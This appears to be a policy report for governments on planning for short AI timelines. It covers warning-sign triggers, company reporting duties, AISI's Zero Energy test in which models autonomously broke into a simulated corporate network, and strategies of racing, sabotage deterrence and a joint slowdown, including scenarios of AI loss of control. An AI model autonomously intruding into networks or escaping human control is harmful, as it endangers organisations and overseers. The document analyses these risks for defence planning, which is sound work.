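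The table lists some possible triggers. Officials disagree about which warning signs to trust, so a ministry should agree on its own list before it needs one.

| Event | Who sees it first | What it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own tests suggest dangerous hacking ability | The company | Stronger security before release | The company judges its own model |
| A model breaks into a government's test network | The testing agency | Advice to reduce exposure to the internet | The agency tests only models it can get |
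| AI noticeably speeds up AI research | The company and any evaluators inside it | Construction of the strongest protection | Hard to measure, and mostly secret |
| Software firms fix far more flaws than usual | Everyone | Faster installation of updates | The ability to find flaws already exists |
| Successful attacks rise sharply | Victims and police | Emergency measures | Too late for most protection |

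Britain's experience in 2026 shows why the last two events need separate triggers. In November, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software firms were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them, so a ministry that had decided to wait for more attacks would not yet have acted.

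Earlier signs produce more false alarms. That matters little if the response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as limiting staff access for a month. But the most expensive measures usually take longest, so they must be started on the earliest and least reliable signs. A planner can reduce this problem by using a weak sign to start the design work and a stronger one to start construction.

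OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026, a real example of a trigger taking effect. The company's preparedness framework, first published in 2023, sets out what it must do if a model reaches certain levels of danger. After internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It increased testing and security, and slowed development until the right safeguards were in place.

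The rule was useful because it applied when OpenAI could not rule out the danger, so the company did not have to wait for proof, and because OpenAI had chosen the response in advance. However, the company wrote the rule, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for urgency, so outsiders can't tell whether the test results would have been enough on their own.

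### What reporting duties add

AI companies see most of the early warnings in the table before anyone else. OpenAI told the White House about Astra voluntarily, but a ministry can't plan on every company doing the same. Allied governments have even less assurance of being told. In *AI 2027*, the British government hears nothing about Agent-3 while the company uses it internally.

Amodei proposes a law that would make companies report earlier. They would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and evaluators working inside each company would check whether its safety practices work as described. Lifland (2026) supports all of these requirements in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response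 for the AI Futures Project.

Earlier reporting mainly gives planners more time. In the example above, officials heard about faster AI research after four months and had six months left to act. If a reporting duty meant they heard within two weeks, they would have nine and a half months. For a measure that starts only after the trigger, earlier reporting helps as much as building the measure three and a half months faster, and is probably much cheaper.

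Requiring companies to report when they start training a model would give more warning than requiring a report only at release. But nobody could test the model yet, so the early report could only describe what the company expects. A ministry could use that report to start planning, then wait for test results before spending much money.

Reporting duties do not help if the company misses the event, as OpenAI reportedly did at first with the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators inside the company might catch some of what its own staff miss, though they also depend on its records. A public report could also help an attacker, so reporting duties should let companies give dangerous details to the government first, with a deadline for telling everyone else what they need to know.

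Amodei would also let the government block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. He wants a clear procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes under any procedure, because the science of assessing such risks is still immature. This is a good reason to tie the first responses to events that are easy to verify, such as a model breaking into a particular test network, and to rely on harder judgements only for measures that can wait.

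### The earlier switch to new encryption

In late 2026, faster AI progress led governments and companies to change several security decisions, including one about encryption. Future quantum computers could break some of the encryption that now protects the internet, and post-quantum cryptography is a set of encryption methods designed to withstand them. According to AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026), American and British authorities had set the start of 2031 as a goal for switching to these methods.

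On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they would switch their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out", starting with the most critical. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use today while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding the details. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

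Observed capability prompted this decision, but a scenario made it faster to carry out. The replacement methods were available only because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. If they had waited for such a computer to exist, the companies would now have to design and test new methods before they could start switching. Preparation for one threat therefore shortened the response to another, which is roughly what planners hope for from no-regrets measures.

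The value of the earlier date depends on when an attacker finds the same weaknesses. Outsiders can't estimate that timing well without knowing which methods are affected. But two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, and both point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. It would therefore be unwise to assume that everyone else will need until 2031.

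Encryption may also have to be upgraded before anyone can break it. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption can be broken. Switching to stronger encryption in 2031 won't protect a message sent in 2027 that has to stay secret until 2037. A ministry should therefore start with the systems that carry the secrets it must keep longest, even if other systems are easier to switch.

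Other organisations have been less specific. On 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the US government's call for a faster switch. They promised to help others switch "as soon as possible" but gave no date, so planners can't check their progress or tell whether they will be late.

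### The British network test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended one. AISI then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

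AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. Experts had spent five months building the network, and AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

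The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the public versions from hacking, but a thief with a copy of the weights could do the same. The result is therefore another reason to protect weights, and a reason to defend other systems against anyone who steals them.

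The NCSC responded the same day, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. These measures are sensible for a threat that has already arrived, because an organisation can start on all of them immediately.

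An observed capability also prompted this advice, but officials had already been using forecasts. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence, and that the timeline was "not years, it is months". The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* had also projected the threat to 2028. Organisations already had these forecasts when the test gave the NCSC a concrete reason to tell them to act now.

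Zero Energy also exposed a problem with using tests as triggers. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, and the next model tested succeeded every time. A ministry that had planned to begin preparing when models succeeded in half their attempts would have had no warning. It would have done better to track how far models got before they failed, or to use a series of networks that increased in difficulty by smaller steps. AISI now needs a harder network, since a test that the best models always pass can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

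### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure the weights and better align the model with its developers' goals. No incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

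Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model's figure was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the six weeks, and staff could use any improved algorithms in the later training run.

But two or three days is a poor measure of what the delay does for security. In most of the calculations, the planner treats the threat's arrival as fixed and tries to finish the protection sooner. Anthropic can also choose when to train the model. Nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet, so the delay gives the company's security team six more weeks before it has a new model to protect. That could help a great deal if an important security improvement is due in December, but the delay achieves almost nothing if the improvement is due in 2028.

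Outsiders don't know which is closer to the truth. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished training one group of models and be using the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Evaluators with access to the company's plans could probably answer that. Meanwhile, planners should treat the delay as a useful precedent but not assume it has made the weights secure.

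Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of the company's AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The shorter period burdens Anthropic less, but only the longer one would give a government time to receive a report, decide what to do and carry out even a fairly quick measure.

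The reasons for the training delay were more mixed than those for the switch in encryption. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the very fast progress since the summer as one reason to slow down, so observed capability played a part. But Anthropic acted on what it expected of a model that did not exist yet, and nothing had gone wrong. In that sense the company was planning around a scenario, though there is no sign that it used *AI 2027* or any other published one.

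Competition may make such decisions rare. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing everyone down together, partly to leave time for new security measures. Six weeks is enough to finish a security project that is nearly ready, but *AI 2027* allows a year for reaching level 5, and RAND thought some of the work might take several years.

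## Choosing a national strategy: race, deter or slow down together

A government has to decide whether to race its rivals to superintelligence, threaten to sabotage their AI projects, or agree with them to slow down. People with similar timelines have recommended different strategies. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected AGI around 2027 and wanted the United States to build it first. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also set their scenario in 2027, but they now want the United States and China to slow down together.

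### Racing for a lead

Aschenbrenner made his case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He begins with military power. Superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, so its owner could complete decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War, when the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks in a 100-hour ground war, while the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let a country find and disable its rival's nuclear weapons.

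He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. Developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff to check that they can control what they are building. A country two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause.

Aschenbrenner expects any early treaty to fail because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could win by secretly building some more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits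 and stay out of China's affairs.

Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to hurry in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how close anyone is and rivals can easily misjudge each other, and that faster development would shorten this period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that haste is already making developers cut corners.

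In *Situational Awareness* (For Our Posterity), Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon called for one. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as outdoing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of the term. It stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy, according to Martina and Tong (2024) in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*.

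*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year's work on how to set up such a crash programme, concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, the programme would speed up China's AI as well. Two years after the commission's report, private companies still build the leading American models and largely choose their own pace, though the Pentagon has adopted a policy of putting speed first in its own use of AI.

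The United States can also keep a lead by holding China back. Anthropic argues that democracies already have the advantage and mainly need to avoid wasting it, above all by keeping China from catching up with American computing power. This is a better case for racing, because export controls can widen the gap without forcing American developers to hurry.

The main weakness of either version is that the lead may be too small. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead, but if Amodei is right that the American lead is rarely more than a year, a six-month pause would usually use up at least half of it. The leader would also have to be willing to pause. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues expect the winner to have little lead and not to slow down alone. They add that even if the winner kept control of its superintelligences, a tiny group, or one person, would command the only ones in the world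 for some months.

Aschenbrenner expects countries that are falling behind to be strongly tempted to disable the leader's data centres before it is too late. He treats this as a danger of the race, while others have tried to base a strategy on it.

### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no major power can trust a rival that alone has superintelligence, or be sure that the rival would keep control of it. Each will therefore threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to building it. The main example of a line that nobody should cross is "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research fully autonomously.

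The threatened attacks increase in severity. A state might start by secretly sabotaging a rival's training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them. Starting with milder attacks gives the rival a chance to back down.

The best argument for MAIM is that it can begin without trust or a treaty. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that fear of sabotage will lead rivals to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. They think the arrangement only has to last for some years, until countries can agree on something more stable.

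To deter a rival, a state has to know when that rival has crossed the line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, and that a model trained for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up research. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from outside.

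Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between recursion and superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is vague, but it doesn't address the complaint that outsiders might not see the line being crossed. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company can automate its research in secret.

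Mistakes could therefore be common. Suppose the United States and China each review the other's progress every three months, and each review has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the rival has crossed the line. Between them they make 40 reviews in five years, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33%. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr fears what he and two RAND colleagues earlier called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

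Attribution is less of a problem for MAIM than critics suggest. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation has to know whom to retaliate against, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney count the difficulty of identifying a saboteur among the reasons MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford makes that case in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage stops a project in advance, so deterrence only requires a developer to expect that somebody will do it. They are right about the developer, but the victim may still take revenge on the wrong country, as the United States might well do by blaming China if Russia secretly wrecked an American training run.

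The threat also has to be credible, and the criticism on this point is stronger. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the AI exercises MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

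Delay alone may not be enough to deter a government. Suppose it values winning at 100 and loses 5 if an attempt fails, because the project is wrecked. If it cares only about the average result, it should try whenever its chance of success is above about 5%, so sabotage would have to work about 95% of the time to deter it. If failure also led to a wider war, with a further loss of 100, the government would need about a 50% chance of success. Unreliable sabotage can therefore deter a determined state only if it comes with a threat to much more than data centres, which is a more dangerous kind of deterrence.

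Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim that sabotage would always succeed. They argue that even a state that races anyway would have to spend money on protection, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring early warnings. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence, since frightened states may attack each other's projects with or without a doctrine. That is fair, but a public doctrine could make such attacks easier to justify. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

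MAIM also conflicts with some ordinary security measures. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat. MIRI's solution is to set the red line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which other countries can see. Deterrence would then help enforce a limit on advanced AI instead of guarding against the last stage of its development.

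### Slowing down by agreement

MIRI staff have since drafted such a limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts the size of training runs and bans dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has major drawbacks, including that the United States would give up its lead.

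*AI 2040* recommends a slowdown in which AI keeps improving, and presents this "Plan A" as a scenario. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay it until 2040. According to a summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, the two countries declare their computing power, pause the training of new models while they negotiate, and then resume under common rules. Data centres that serve customers stay private, but AI companies publish their training methods and the activity of their training data centres, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

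Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can track new chips from the factory. They can find most existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Each government would then move its chips to licensed data centres that the other could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, so work on it would have to start well before the deal.

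The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% and used it to build a military AI, it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This is one reason why the plan does not delay superintelligence much beyond 2040. Another is that treaties don't last. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Alexander's count, and the START agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted much longer but have also expired. However, *Additional research for Plan A* describes disagreement within the team and "substantial uncertainty" about the estimate for hidden projects.

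In *AI 2040*, the United States and China raise a shared ceiling on AI ability during the 2030s until it reaches the level of the best human experts. Then they stop, keep those AIs in closely guarded data centres, and use them to work out how to control smarter ones. To discourage cheating, each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. *AI 2040* calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

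If Plan A works as intended, it removes the reason to race, because no country has a secret lead and each can undo the other's progress. China has a motive to sign because it is behind and the deal would bring it roughly level. The plan also answers part of Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties by making cheating easier to detect and punish.

The most serious criticism is that if the deal breaks down, a takeoff would be much faster than if there had been no deal. Plan A holds back new software but lets the stock of chips grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses this estimate to calculate that a takeoff would be 25 times faster in 2033 (after two tenfold increases) and 625 times faster in 2040 (after four). A takeoff that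 would have lasted a year would then take about two weeks in 2033, or about 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also have published algorithms that the rules forbid them to use, and a cheat could switch to these at once.

The rival would have to detect the cheating and destroy the data centres within hours or days, and Forethought doubts that it would choose to. Robot factories could soon replace the data centres, so the rival would have to wreck most of both economies as well. China would have an extra reason to hesitate. Under the plan, in 2040 it has 20% of the world's active computing power and the United States has 35%. Both countries also keep chips in storage, divided roughly as chips were before the deal, with 8% for China and 80% for the United States. If China punished American cheating, the American advantage in computing power would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1.

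Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would let a false alarm destroy much of the world's industry. Its better suggestion is for the countries to limit chips first and let software improve slowly, then allow more chips later if that seems safer. Expanding chips first would be hard to reverse, since few governments would agree to scrap valuable data centres. The drawbacks of limiting chips first are that software ideas leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and that people may find the resulting AIs harder to understand.

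Other critics find the politics unconvincing. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests, and that valuable data centres within easy reach invite a surprise attack. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan details how the two rival powers would watch and threaten each other but has no procedures for joint decisions.

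Plan A's supporters don't expect governments to adopt it as written. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance at 3–15%, according to TIMEWELL, a company that published a column on the plan. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. This is easier to start, because Congress can pass a law without waiting for Beijing, but the United States could lose some of its lead if China declined.

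### What the strategies disagree about

| Question | Race | Deter | Slow down together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a lead worth? | It could be decisive, and it buys time for safety | It could be decisive, so rivals won't allow it | It is too short to buy safety, and it concentrates power |
| Can people control superintelligence? | Probably, if the leader can afford to pause | Doubtful, if AIs design their successors with little supervision | Only after years of research |
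| Can rivals verify a deal? | Not during the takeoff | Partly, with spying at first and inspections later | Yes, by tracking chips and inspecting data centres |

The value of a lead depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts. If a country is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts four months, it will have superintelligence before its rival's takeoff starts. If the takeoff lasts three years, the leader will be only a sixth of the way through when its rival's starts. A short takeoff therefore strengthens the case for racing. It also gives a saboteur less time and makes cheating on a treaty more tempting.

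All three strategies become less urgent if takeoff is long. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and at different times in different fields, so no country gets a single chance to dominate the rest. James Fearon, also writing for Perry World House, argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the country that loses the race can still deter the winner, which removes much of the reason to race or to bomb a rival's data centres.

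The judgement on Plan A can depend on how likely humans are thought to be to keep control of AI without it. Forethought points out that if extinction is already 99% likely, making the takeoff 100 times faster can't make matters much worse. If the risk without the deal is only 10%, and a chip shortage would have prevented a rapid takeoff, a deal that lets chips accumulate and then collapses could do great harm by making one possible.

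Inspectors can verify chips more easily than ideas, which are much simpler to hide. Plan A avoids part of this problem by making the ideas public, so inspectors don't have to keep them secret. Inspectors still have to make sure nobody uses forbidden ideas inside a licensed data centre.

These disagreements affect even routine decisions, such as how well to protect a data centre. A country that is racing should make the data centre as hard as possible to attack. Under MAIM, too much protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Plan A deliberately leaves the data centre exposed to the other side. Protecting the model weights from theft fits both racing and deterrence, so a security team can start on that before ministers decide the rest.

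Most countries can neither win the race nor credibly threaten to stop it. Two RAND proposals suit them better, though both were written for the United States. Mazarr proposes combining promises of restraint with good intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose concentrating on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. These measures are useful under any of the other strategies. But they would probably be too weak on their own if one country reached superintelligence within months, which is what worries supporters of racing, deterrence and a joint slowdown.

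### Can a scenario start the race it describes?

Critics of short-timeline scenarios fear that reading about a race will lead officials to join one. If each government thinks the other is about to win, both see speeding up as self-defence, and each then sees the other speed up. An essay in Lawfare argues that if AGI is a decade away, countries don't need to take desperate steps to win by 2027, and safety researchers have time to make progress. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory to argue that a race would make war, loss of control and damage to democracy more likely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

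The history gives this charge some support. The commission asked for its Manhattan Project five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, and *America's Superintelligence Project* credits him with bringing the idea to a wide audience. But people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years, and the commission's purpose is to look for risks from China. The essays probably made the proposal easier to put forward, but that is not the same as causing a race.

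The Two Moonshots exercise, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, offers better evidence. Its players split according to what they believed about the advantage of being first. They had all heard the same 12-month deadline for China, so the deadline can't explain the split. It may have made all the players more willing to take risks, which RAND could test by giving some groups a ten-year deadline.

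Mazarr reads most reports as showing that experts in China see the competition as gradual and care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. He found no sign that leaders in either country expected a sudden, decisive defeat. But he wrote before the acceleration that METR measured in autumn 2026, and he notes that crossing a single obvious threshold could change minds on both sides.

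Supporters of publishing scenarios reply that silence would leave governments unprepared. AI companies openly say that they want to automate their own research, so a rival government doesn't need *AI 2027* to learn this. A RAND essay argues that AGI will give strategists less time to adapt than nuclear weapons did. Alexander, borrowing from the economist Milton Friedman, argues that governments in a crisis turn to whichever plausible plan is ready. If the only finished plan is a crash programme, a frightened government may well choose it.

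The reply is a strong argument for telling officials about short timelines, but it doesn't justify telling them that the winner will take everything. A planner can separate the two claims by briefing ministers on timelines first, then presenting the value of a lead as an open question. That briefing can cover both the case in which the winner dominates and the case in which it loses control of its own AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, loss of control leaves the United States no better off than China.

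## What defence and security institutions have done with these scenarios

A defence institution can use a scenario at four levels: its leaders can read it, its staff can run an exercise on it, a law or directive can require someone to plan for it, and officials can spend money or give orders because of it. These levels are easy to confuse. For example, a minister may read *AI 2027* without changing anything, and a ministry may buy a lot of AI without ever discussing AGI.

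In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, a reference to Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*. When they discussed a pause in AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too. In September 2026 he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Kokotajlo and his co-authors want governments to slow AI down, so Vance may have accepted their account of the race with China but not their remedy. He may also have believed in the race before he read the paper.

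Officials have also taken part in AGI exercises in RAND's Day After series and at the Ottawa workshop. The US Army's exercise in April 2026 did not involve AGI. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for AGI.

| Degree of use | Documented case | What the case leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Vance and *AI 2027* | Whether reading it changed any policy |
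| Exercised | RAND's exercises, the Ottawa workshop | Whether the players' departments changed their plans |
| Written into a mandate | The Pentagon's committee on future AI | Whether the committee has met |
| Acted on with money or orders | The Pentagon's orders to adopt AI quickly | Whether anyone had AGI in mind |

### The committee that has to plan for AGI

Congress sets American defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the act is a good vehicle for AI legislation because it is one of the few bills Congress treats as must-pass. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Section 1535 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law that December, calls it the Artificial Intelligence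 Futures Steering Committee but still includes AGI in its duties.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) gives the committee six tasks. It must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also analyse the forecast path of AI "across multiple time horizons", from current models and agents to new kinds of chip. Two more tasks are to assess what America's adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI, and to work out how to defend against it. Finally, the committee must study how advanced AI would affect commanders and produce a strategy that covers guardrails, human override, funding and staff.

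This is much of what a planner does with a scenario, and the mention of several time horizons should discourage the committee from settling on one date. But the act defines AI without defining AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) explained the term using IBM's definition, AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. The committee could adopt that definition or a looser one that current models nearly meet, and the choice would shift its forecast by years.

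The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. These officials control programmes and budgets, so they could put a plan into effect. The under secretary for policy, whose office writes defence strategy, is not on the list, though the secretary can add members.

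The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The committee ends on 31 December 2027, the same month superintelligence arrives in the *AI 2027* scenario.

The report's date is also awkward because the president's budget request is due by law the next day, the first Monday in February 2027. If the findings reach budget staff only when the report is released, the first defence budget the Pentagon could build around them starts in October 2028. Congress could add money sooner, and the co-chairs could act on drafts. But a measure that waits for the normal budget cycle and then takes two years to put in place would not be ready until late 2030.

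Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or money. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its members, who already have full-time jobs, will delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. Those subordinates could write a report that meets the legal requirements but postpones the difficult disagreements. Depending on when it first convened, the committee might meet only three or four times before the deadline. Basumallik and colleagues still think the committee could be valuable, because a duty to report to Congress can make a busy department pay attention, and the eleven months after the report could matter more than the report.

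No public material found by 30 June 2026 showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether it had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of public material is only weak evidence against them. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the committee existed and thought there was a 70% chance that such a committee would leave no public trace. Finding no trace should lower their confidence only to about 74%.

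Congress can also request briefings. On 3 March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks wrote that nobody knows whether AI will match humans quickly or slowly, and that the department should prepare for a variety of possibilities.

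The questions Banks suggests are more specific than the law. Could AI become so good at AI research that one side gains a lasting lead? How would the United States detect that China was close to this, or had built a secret data centre? What methods would China use to sabotage American AI? Banks does not mention *AI 2027*, but a planner who had read it would ask much the same questions.

The public part of the January report should show how seriously the committee took its task. A useful version would define AGI, give probabilities for several dates, and identify the protective measures that take longest to put in place. If it only describes promising technologies, ministers in allied countries will learn little from it.

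Other sections of the same act deal with individual parts of a short-timeline scenario. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 requires the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The agency can do this without any view on when AGI will arrive. Section 1513 requires security standards for the Pentagon's AI suppliers, but also requires the department to weigh the standards' benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

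### Orders to adopt AI quickly

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after Congress created the committee, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. Basumallik and colleagues quote its slogan, "speed wins", and its judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has its usual meaning in AI, the Pentagon had already given a general answer to one of the questions Congress wanted the committee to study.

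The same day, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against it. The dispute also matters for crisis planning, because several of RAND's players expected to depend on AI companies for expertise during an attack, and a government will find that harder if it is in conflict with a leading one.

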